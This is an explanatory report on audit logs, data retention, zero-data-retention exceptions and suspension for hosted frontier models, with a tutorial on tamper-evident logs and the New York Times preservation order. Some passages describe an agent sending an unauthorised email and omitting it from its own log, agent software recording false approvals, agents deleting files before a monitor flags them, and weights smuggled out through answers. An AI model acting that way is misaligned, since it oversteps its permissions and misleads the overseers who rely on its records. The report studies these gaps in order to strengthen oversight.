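# Audit logs, data retention and emergency suspension as controls over deployed frontier AI models

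## How a cloud-hosted model is served, logged and switched off

A cloud-hosted AI model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. Users reach the model over a network and never hold a copy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer their strongest models this way.

Cloud hosting gives the operator three controls over a model already in use. An audit log is a time-ordered record of who did what, which lets someone check events afterwards. The data retention period limits how far back they can check, because the operator deletes each record when its period ends. Suspension temporarily stops use for one account, one feature, one group of users or everyone.

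Several parties are involved in these controls. The developer trains the model and sets most of the rules. A cloud partner such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft may serve the model from its own data centres. Business customers build products on the model, and the end users of those products often have no account with the developer. A law or a court can require a provider to keep records, and a government order can require it to cut off access.

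Which company holds the records depends on how the customer accesses the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic processes the data of customers who use its own API, while the cloud provider processes data under its own terms for customers who use Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Claude. Microsoft runs separate abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it hosts. It lets approved customers opt out of human review but warns that detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

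### The path of a request

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks a claims program to summarise a file. The program sends the text to the provider's API (application programming interface), the address where other software can reach the model. The request includes a key that belongs to an organisation and often to a project within it.

That key helps determine whether the provider stores a request and which models the user can reach. Anthropic offers some users of Claude Code, its programming tool, zero data retention (ZDR), which means that it does not store prompts or responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. ZDR covers only sessions that authenticate into the organisation that has it, so a programmer who signs in with a personal account is not covered. Access to particular models also depends on the organisation or project. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity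 checks*, the company opens its specialist security models to approved organisations and projects, and knowing a model's name is not enough to use it. Anthropic's server rejects requests for a model that the organisation may not use, whatever the settings on the user's machine.

At this first step the operator can record the key, the time, the size of the request and the network address it came from. It can also refuse requests from that key or from the whole organisation. It does not know which employee sent the request, so OpenAI recommends that customers attach a safety identifier, a scrambled username or email address that stays the same for each person. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may cut off that one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off everyone at the insurer.

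The operator next chooses a model version and a machine. Customers can request a model by an alias, and the operator decides which version the alias refers to, so it can replace a version without customers changing their code. OpenAI chooses the machine based on current load and the first tokens (word fragments the model reads) of the prompt.

Faults in serving a model are hard to trace. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, InfoQ (2025) reported. Anthropic serves Claude on several kinds of chip, and the bugs produced different symptoms on each. To trace such faults, an engineer would need a log of which model version and which group of servers answered each request, not just the name of the requested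 model. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that this protected users but slowed the diagnosis.

Safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or response is harmful, can intervene before the user sees anything. OpenAI may delay the response while it runs extra checks, and if the request fails them, the user receives no text. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, emails a warning to any organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels, and withdraws that organisation's access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. When OpenAI is confident that one user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's safety identifier, which it says it cannot currently unblock.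 These penalties apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI can also block individual cybersecurity requests from customers with ZDR, sometimes partway through an answer. This is plausibly because a provider with no stored text to review later has to act while the request is in progress.

The model then computes its answer, and the server sends it back token by token. The operator can halt the stream at any point, but the words already on the employee's screen stay there. After delivery, the operator may store the prompt, the answer and the classifier's verdict.

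Many requests now involve tools that let the model search the web, run code or change files. Where a tool runs determines who can record what it does. Anthropic's bash tool, which executes commands, runs on the customer's machines, so Anthropic receives the command the model wrote and whatever result the customer's program returns. Its code execution tool runs in a container, a sealed-off workspace on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic keeps the container's data for up to 30 days. Requests may also pass to outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to other software, and those services follow their own retention rules. The complete record of an agent's work over one afternoon can therefore be spread across the logs of three or four companies.

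The most reliable time to stop a harmful tool call is just before it runs, and only the customer can do that for tools that run on the customer's side. OpenAI advises customers whose agents do sensitive security work to compare each proposed call with the approved scope, hold doubtful calls for human review, and refuse them if no reviewer is available.

### Four kinds of stored data

Providers hold several kinds of data about the same request, under different rules, and a promise about one kind often leaves the others untouched.

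| Kind of data | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, responses, classifier results | Finding and investigating misuse |
| Application state | Conversations, files, queued jobs, cached computations | Making a feature work |
| Metadata | Account, time, size, network address | Running and billing the service |
| Staff-access log | Which team viewed which message, when and why | Letting customers check on the provider's employees |

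OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for API use by default and keeps most of them for up to 30 days. Providers want the text itself because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples, which its classifiers can recognise only by analysing many prompts and outputs together. This cross-request detection fails if the provider has already deleted the earlier requests. Approved OpenAI customers can have their content excluded from these logs, but OpenAI scans all customers' incoming images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review.

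How long a provider keeps application state depends on the feature that uses it. When a customer sends OpenAI a long job to run in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's program can retrieve it. OpenAI keeps audio outputs for an hour so that a spoken exchange can continue. Its Conversations service keeps a conversation until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic's batch service, which processes requests in bulk, keeps its data for 29 days. Anthropic lets ZDR customers use such services through its API, but treats this as a choice to give up ZDR for that data. Anthropic is stricter in Claude Code for enterprises, where it disables certain features that need storage.

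Prompt caches are application state too. Before a model answers, it computes intermediate results, called key-value tensors, for each token of the prompt. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, so operators save money by keeping these results. OpenAI stores the tensors, but not the tokens, on the machine that computed them. It reuses them only when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, for at least 1,024 tokens on recent models. Customers may choose a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, which affects price and reuse. A separate limit caps storage at 24 hours. Microsoft clears its in-memory caches within an hour of their last use and does not share caches between subscriptions.

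An investigator would learn little from a cache. However, a user might be able to detect another user's text by submitting guesses and watching for a faster or cheaper response, which indicates a match. OpenAI lets businesses assign separate cache keys to their customers partly to prevent this.

The line between metadata and content is not always clear. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics, billing information and other records without customer content, and its promise to store content in a chosen region does not cover these records. It also counts a classifier's output as metadata derived from content. An arrangement that excludes only content from retention would therefore seem to allow the classifier's output to be kept after the prompt itself is gone.

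OpenAI uses the term "audit logs" for the administrative records of its API platform, which list events such as a new key, a new user or a changed setting. These logs contain no prompts or responses, so a customer cannot use them to find out what its employees asked the model. Zero data retention (ZDR) does not affect them.

Staff-access logs let customers check when the provider's employees have viewed their data. In Google Cloud, Cloud Audit Logs show what members of the customer's own organisation did, and Access Transparency logs show what Google's personnel did. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a similar service for eligible customers. Each time an employee views covered content, the customer receives an entry with the time, the message's identifier, a reason code, such as a safety review, and the employee's department but not their name. Automated processing creates no such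 entry, so an empty log means that nobody at Anthropic viewed the covered content, though classifiers may have read all of it.

The service also logs when Anthropic preserves content for longer than usual. This matters most to customers who hold a customer-managed key, an encryption key they can withdraw to make stored data unreadable. Anthropic re-encrypts preserved content so that it no longer depends on that key, and customers learn from the log entry that withdrawing the key will no longer make that content unreadable.

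### Recording, looking back and stopping

A log entry helps stop harm only if a person or program reads it and has the power to act. Anthropic says its staff-access log "records access; it does not grant or restrict it", and entries can take two business days to reach the customer. The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to stop it. If that delay is long, even a complete log may only record damage already done.

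Logging can also fail without the provider noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones and left a setting out of one of them, so the platform stopped recording administrative audit events for the endpoints it had moved. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a drop in the number of events. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers on 19 February 2026 and fixed the cause in under two and a half hours. Its engineers could rebuild many of the missing entries from other databases, but they could not recover the field that identified who had acted, including the user and network address.

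How much an investigator can learn about an intrusion discovered late depends on how long logs are kept. With a 30-day retention period, an investigator who hears of an intrusion 40 days after it began will find the first ten days missing. A longer period would help, but it would also mean storing more private text that staff might read or a court might demand.

Providers can suspend a single chat, ban an account or withdraw a model from everyone. OpenAI pauses a chat when an agent may have strayed from its instructions, and the user can sometimes review the work and let it continue. For requests under ZDR, the chat ends instead, and OpenAI cannot explain in detail what it detected. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million account bans from July to December 2025. Providers therefore use bans routinely, but the total does not measure how much misuse they prevented,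 since a banned person may return under another name. OpenAI asks its business customers to guard against such returns.

None of these steps undoes actions already taken. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automated system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that they have misread the user's instructions. The review runs while the agent works and does not delay it, so an agent may, for example, delete files before the system flags a problem. OpenAI tells customers who receive a block to send no further actions, preserve their records and inspect the changes already made. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, so the customer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

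The system automatically blocks a conversation only if the customer uses one of three technical methods that let OpenAI recognise the next request as a continuation. For other requests to the same interface, it can send an alert but will not stop the conversation automatically. It does not cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface.

### Hosted models and published weights

All of this assumes that the weights stay on the operator's servers. Some developers publish them instead, so anyone can download and run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, restrict or block access when someone misuses it, whereas publication is irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that people who hold the weights can copy, alter and redistribute them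 without the developer seeing it. A host can also give every user a corrected version at once, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer of open weights cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

OpenAI both hosts models and releases open-weight ones. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could neither add safeguards to these two open-weight models nor revoke access to them after release. Its researchers therefore tested for misuse beforehand by retraining the larger model, as an attacker might, for harmful work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They judged that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model already came close. If they were wrong, OpenAI could not withdraw the model as it could one it hosted.

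After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can still provide some oversight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points to the platforms that distribute weights and the companies that deploy them, which can verify customers' identities and monitor use. A company that rents out an open model from its own servers can log its customers' activity and suspend their access, much as OpenAI does. But those customers can download the same weights and keep using the model without that company.

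Hosting gives the provider no control over an answer already delivered. If a user has saved working attack code that a model wrote, the user still has it after the provider closes the account, however complete the logs are. Suspension can only prevent further answers, and how much that helps depends on what other models the user can access. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. By that estimate, a user who loses access to a leading hosted model can switch to an open model about as good as the leading models of a year earlier, and run it on a machine where no provider keeps a log.

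## Before 2023: audit logs that reveal tampering

The company that runs a cloud-hosted model also writes the logs that outsiders would need to check its conduct. The company could delete an embarrassing entry, and so could an employee acting alone or an intruder who had taken over the logging server and wanted to hide the break-in. An ordinary log is a file that can be edited without showing the change.

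Computer security researchers studied log tampering long before companies deployed language models. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect log entries on a machine that an attacker might later capture. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the start.

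Both designs produce a tamper-evident log, in which other people can detect a later change or deletion. Nobody could change a tamper-proof log at all. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

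### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to compute the input from the hash alone. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint of a log entry.

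In a hash chain, each hash is computed from a new log entry and the previous hash, so editing an entry changes its hash and every later one. An auditor who saved the latest hash before the edit can recompute the chain and detect the change because the result no longer matches.

Without that saved copy, a simple chain offers little protection. Hashing requires no secret, so an intruder who edits the first entry can recompute all the later hashes and leave a chain that looks valid. Schneier and Kelsey closed this gap with secret keys that the machine destroys as it goes. Before logging starts, the machine shares a first key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine then does the following:

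1. It encrypts the entry.
2. It hashes the encrypted entry together with the previous link of the chain, which gives the new link.
3. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new link. Only someone with that key can produce the right code.
4. It hashes the current key to get the next one and erases the old key.

If E is the encrypted entry, W its type, Y the link, Z the code and A the key, then Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, Eⱼ, Wⱼ), Zⱼ is the code for Yⱼ under Aⱼ, and Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ).

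An intruder who takes over the logging machine just after the 500th entry finds only the key for the 501st. Because hashes cannot be reversed, the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys, and so cannot read the old entries or forge codes for altered ones. The trusted computer has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every entry. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

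After the takeover, however, the intruder controls what the machine writes. The owner can limit the damage by having the two machines communicate more often, and Schneier and Kelsey suggest basing the interval on how often the owner expects a break-in. They also suggest that machines record each other's latest links, so that an intruder who captures one machine cannot rewrite its history without contradicting the others' records.

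### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that an old entry belongs to the log, the operator must supply the data for every entry between it and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach calculated that the proof would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Their own design uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, and its proof needed about 3 KB.

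Suppose an insurer's AI agent opens a claim file, emails a summary, deletes two photographs and closes the file, and a logger records each action as an entry. The logger hashes the four entries to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D together to get CD, and AB and CD together to get the root. The operator later rewrites the third entry to hide the deletion.

| Hash | What it covers | After the change to entry 3 |
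|---|---|---|
| A | Entry 1 | Same |
| B | Entry 2 | Same |
| C | Entry 3 | Different |
| D | Entry 4 | Same |
| AB | A and B | Same |
| CD | C and D | Different |
| Root | AB and CD | Different |

*Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, uses a similar tree to explain that a change to any record changes the hash at every level above it. Anyone who saved the 32-byte root can detect the change, even if they never saw an entry. If they also saved AB and CD, they can tell that the change is in the second half of the log.

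The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the real site, and website owners can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their name. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) specify a tree, which they describe as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, and two kinds of proof that a log can supply.

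An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry above, the operator supplies D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the root. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of one million entries needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The proof reveals none of the other entries' text. Proofs in Crosby and Wallach's prototype were longer, partly because it stored searchable labels beside each hash.

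A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root, AB, when the insurer's log had two entries. The log now has four entries, so the operator supplies CD, and the auditor combines it with AB. If the result matches the current root, the first two entries have not changed. For a million-entry log, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

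In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware produced the digital signatures. A busy server could therefore already have kept a log that reveals tampering.

### Witnesses and split views

An operator can pass all these checks and still cheat by keeping two logs. It could give a regulator a log that includes the deleted photographs and the insurer one that omits them. Each log would have its own root and valid proofs, so the regulator and the insurer would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

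Crosby and Wallach solve this by having clients send every signed root they receive to outside auditors, who compare the roots and demand consistency proofs. At least one auditor must be honest. The operator could instead publish the root where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

Some newer systems use witnesses, independent parties that sign each root before anyone relies on it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues. A witness can remember the last root it signed and refuse to sign a new one without a consistency proof. Users reject any root that too few witnesses have signed. This arrangement suits private records such as prompts, because witnesses see only hashes, not the text.

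In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds. They generated a log of 10,000 synthetic actions by an AI agent and tampered with it at ten positions. A hash chain caught every reordering but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a Merkle tree caught those changes too. Neither method caught a fork, in which the log splits into two valid histories. The researchers detected all ten forks only after they also stored the original Merkle roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

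Outside copies of the root help only if someone checks the log against them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can freely alter the entries that root covers.

### What a valid log can miss

None of these methods can reveal an event that the logger never recorded. When OpenAI's platform stopped recording some administrative events in November 2025, a hash chain over the remaining entries would have passed every check because the missing events had never been added to it.

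Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs them. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart from that log alone. Signatures don't help, since they cover only what the agent wrote. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications, and the chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged them all.

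Zhao recommends keeping a second record, written by a component the agent does not control. In a made-up example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's signed log is valid and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. Comparing the records reveals the gap but not who sent the fourth email, since a person might have used the same account. Zhao shows that one unapproved email by the agent would disprove the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need records that would have captured every such email.

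A valid log can also contain false statements. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey says that these logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. If an agent's software falsely records that a user approved a payment, the hash chain will preserve that entry just as it would a true one.

Figuera tries to solve both problems by having the service that receives the agent's request record it. Under his Sello protocol, for example, a mail service that handles an agent's email would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a Merkle log with witnesses. The agent cannot forge the receipt because it lacks the service's key. Having an agent's records scattered across several companies would become an advantage, since the owner could check one company's account against another's. But a service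 could conspire with the agent's operator, and an action that involves no participating service would leave no receipt. Figuera concedes that services currently have no incentive to take part.

A hash also cannot restore text after the operator deletes it. If someone else has a copy, an investigator can use the hash to check whether the copy matches the original. Without a copy, the investigator knows only that the entry existed.

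### Deleting the text and keeping the hash

That last limitation can help protect privacy. After 30 days, for example, a provider could delete a prompt and keep only its hash. The rest of the tree would still pass its checks. If a customer later disputed what it had asked the model, it could produce its own copy of the prompt to check against the hash.

Crosby and Wallach show how an operator could also prove that it deleted only what its rules allowed. The logger marks each entry that it must keep, and every hash above that entry in the tree. The auditor can then check that no marked entry lies beneath a deleted branch. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept the events from a single computer and purged the other 98%, which reduced the tree to about 2% of its former size on disk. Such a proof could help a provider under a legal hold, a duty to keep records that it would otherwise delete. Auditors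 would have to finish any checks that depend on an entry before the operator deletes it.

The remaining hash can reveal private information if the text is easy to guess. Suppose a log entry contains only a date of birth. A century has about 36,500 possible dates, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in under a second and see which one matches. The same attack works on a longer entry if the attacker already knows the rest of it. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random value to the text before hashing it and erase that value along with the text. A customer who wants to prove the contents later would need to keep a copy of both the text and the random value.

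Encrypting the stored text does not by itself solve the problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the details of each action and store them separately from the log, which holds a hash of the unencrypted details. The operator can make the details unreadable by destroying the encryption keys, but anyone with the log can still test guesses against that hash. Destroying the key for one action is not enough, because the operator can recompute it from the key for the whole batch. The log also keeps the time of each action and the name of the tool in plain text. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. They say compliance depends partly on whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. Schneier and Kelsey's chain hashes the encrypted entry instead, so no one can test guesses against the hash once the key is destroyed.

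### Applications to AI models and agents

Researchers have recently proposed such logs for inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes an "inference ledger", a Merkle tree with one leaf for each inference record. The ledger is meant to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers. The scheme works only if the operator logs every message correctly, which the paper lists as an assumption. It suggests a trusted logging device with its own signing key as one safeguard.

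*IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses the risk that a provider might not be running the model it advertises. As the model writes an answer, the provider records the numerical scores behind each choice of token. It sends the customer the answer with a cryptographic commitment to those scores, so that any later change to them can be detected. Auditors pose as ordinary customers and ask for proof at random. The paper estimates that the provider would need to store about 1 KB per token, or roughly 1 MB for a thousand-token answer, until the deadline for requesting an audit passes.

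Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the time and storage needed to log agents' events. Their full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each synthetic event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign its root. When they replayed 38 events from five real programming tasks, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. At the synthetic rates, a billion events would take half a terabyte of storage and roughly 97 hours of processor time, most of it spent closing and signing batches. A large provider could easily supply that, although a test on one computer gives little evidence of how hard it would be to coordinate logs across thousands of servers.

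The researchers projected that publishing one root for every 100 events would add $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent performs one action per second, an intruder could alter up to the last 100 seconds of the log before the next root is published. Publishing ten times as often would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23. A trusted outside auditor could hold the roots for less, but the parties to a dispute would have to agree on the auditor in advance.

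The tools that models use need records too. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a Merkle log of signed manifests, which a system checks before execution. The log's protection against tampering also depends on sending its Merkle roots outside the system.

Standards bodies and researchers have started to ask for tamper evidence. Zhao quotes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft would require tamper evidence for agents' audit records but creates no legal duty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for organisations that deploy agents to include it in their logging. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic event logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses, but Bindschaedler and colleagues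 note that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

There is little evidence that frontier providers use these methods. Figuera says that every commercial product for monitoring agents collects its records from the agent or its operator's systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud activity logs with chained hashes but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator. They also mention Microsoft's audit logging for its Copilot assistant, but don't describe any cryptographic protection. Neither paper names a frontier developer that keeps prompts and responses in a tamper-evident log, though a developer could do so without announcing it. Anthropic calls its log of staff access tamper-proof, which is a stronger claim than cryptography alone can support. A customer would need an earlier root from a source that Anthropic does not control to check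 even the weaker claim that the log is tamper-evident.

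## 2023 to early 2026: how long providers keep conversations, and who can demand them

A hash can prove what a conversation contained only if someone still has the text. Providers promise to delete that text after a period that varies by company, product and contract, but courts can order them to keep it.

### The 30-day default

On 1 March 2023, OpenAI announced a 30-day default retention period for API data, with stricter terms for customers who needed them. From the same day, it stopped training its models on API data unless the customer opted in. By February 2024 the limit was part of its standard contract. In its *Data processing addendum*, OpenAI promised to delete API data after at most 30 days unless a law required the company to keep it. OpenAI's current terms also allow it to keep data longer when doing so is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from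 harm".

Anthropic later adopted the same 30-day period for API inputs and outputs. Its *How long do you store personal data?* gave 90 days in July 2024, whereas *How long do you store my organization's data?* now gives 30. Anthropic also cut the time it keeps users' feedback from ten years to five. But it became stricter about suspected misuse. In 2024, according to its *Data input controls and audit*, it kept flagged text for two years only if the text came from consumer products or trial services. It now keeps business customers' flagged text for two years too.

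Google keeps prompts and responses from its Gemini API for 55 days. Google Cloud, which also sells access to Gemini models, logs less but may keep the logs longer. Its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* states that, for most of Google's own models, the company may log a customer's prompts once a classifier has detected suspicious activity and may then store them for up to 90 days. The limit was 30 days in September 2025. A customer cannot make these logs unreadable by withdrawing its own encryption key, because Google does not encrypt them with that key.

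The 30 days start at different times for an API and a chat service. If the insurer's claims program sends OpenAI a request on 1 March, OpenAI normally deletes it by the end of the month. If an employee types the same text into ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps it until the employee deletes the chat, possibly for years, and then has 30 days to remove it from its systems.

The table shows the retention periods in force in late 2026. They come from the companies' own policies, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

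| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |
| Business chat products | The customer's administrator sets the period (Enterprise and Edu) | No limit unless the customer sets one (Enterprise) | Separate terms may apply to work accounts |
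| API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days for the Gemini API; flagged prompts only on Google Cloud |
| Flagged content | Longer than 30 days if needed to prevent harm | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |
| Chats that users allow for training | Chats already separated from the account can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, without identifying details | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |

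A user who deletes a chat may not know how long the provider will keep it. A temporary ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Anthropic's policy allows it to keep a conversation for two years instead of 30 days if its automated systems flag the text as a violation. A novelist's harmless question about poisons could stay on file that long if a classifier wrongly flagged it. The company can also keep the classifier's score for five years after it deletes the text, when nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the score was fair.

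Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period for training data in 2025. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training on their chats. Anyone who had not decided by then had to choose before using Claude again. The five-year period covers only chats that users start or resume after allowing training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained.

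### Zero data retention and its exceptions

A 30-day retention period was too long for some businesses. In late 2025, only customers who qualified for zero data retention (ZDR) could get Anthropic to sign the agreement that US health-privacy law requires for handling patient data. Customers must be approved for one of OpenAI's reduced-logging arrangements before it will store their data in a region outside the United States.

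OpenAI offers two main versions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention (ZDR). Both keep prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets the customer use features that store data, while ZDR switches off storage in OpenAI's two main text interfaces, even if the customer's program requests it. In return, customers take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

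On the Gemini API, customers apply for ZDR one project at a time. Google removes the text, network addresses and account identifiers from an approved project's records before logging them, according to its *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*. On Google Cloud, customers with a master agreement are exempt by default from prompt logging for most of Google's own models. Customers who accepted the standard online terms are not exempt, so a small company could have its prompts logged when a large company using the same model would not.

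A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) at OpenAI must apply for it again when using OpenAI's flagship models through Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Until OpenAI approves that request, Google stores the customer's prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

All three companies make exceptions:

- The law may require storage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both allow for this.
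- OpenAI still keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for review.
- Anthropic may store text where it needs to combat misuse, and it always keeps its classifiers' results.
- OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep that customer's flagged text and let its staff read it.
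- Some models are ineligible. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required customers to accept retention before they can use its most capable ones.
- Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and Google's Deep Research agent stores prompts and search results for seven days.
- ZDR may not cover what outside websites receive when a model searches the web.

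Customers can trigger some of these exceptions without realising it. Google stores prompts and answers for 30 days when a Gemini API customer has the model base its answers on Google Search, and the customer cannot turn this off. On Google Cloud, the same feature stores search queries for up to three days without linking them to the customer. Another Gemini interface saves conversations unless the customer's program tells it not to. ZDR is most reliable for plain text requests and answers, and customers need to check each added feature separately.

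### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT's answers reproduce their articles. Stored conversations could show how often this happens, but the news organisations also allege that OpenAI has deleted a significant share of consumer conversations since 27 December 2023, the day the Times sued.

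The dispute over deletion reached the court in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence, recounts in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that she at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "preserve everything" request, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

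The news organisations tried again in May. Wang noted that OpenAI had still not told her whether it would save those chats without a court order. On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that a privacy law might require it to delete.

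OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider in a letter dated the next day. It wrote that the order would force it to disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little.

Wang refused on 16 May, doubting that the deleted chats resembled the ones OpenAI had kept. At the January hearing she had imagined a user who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did this, a sample of the surviving chats, however large, would understate the copying. She had no evidence that users were doing this, and she did not decide whether the burden of preserving everything was proportionate.

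At a hearing on 27 May, the judge tried to reassure users that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was affected:

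| Product | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without ZDR | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with ZDR | No |

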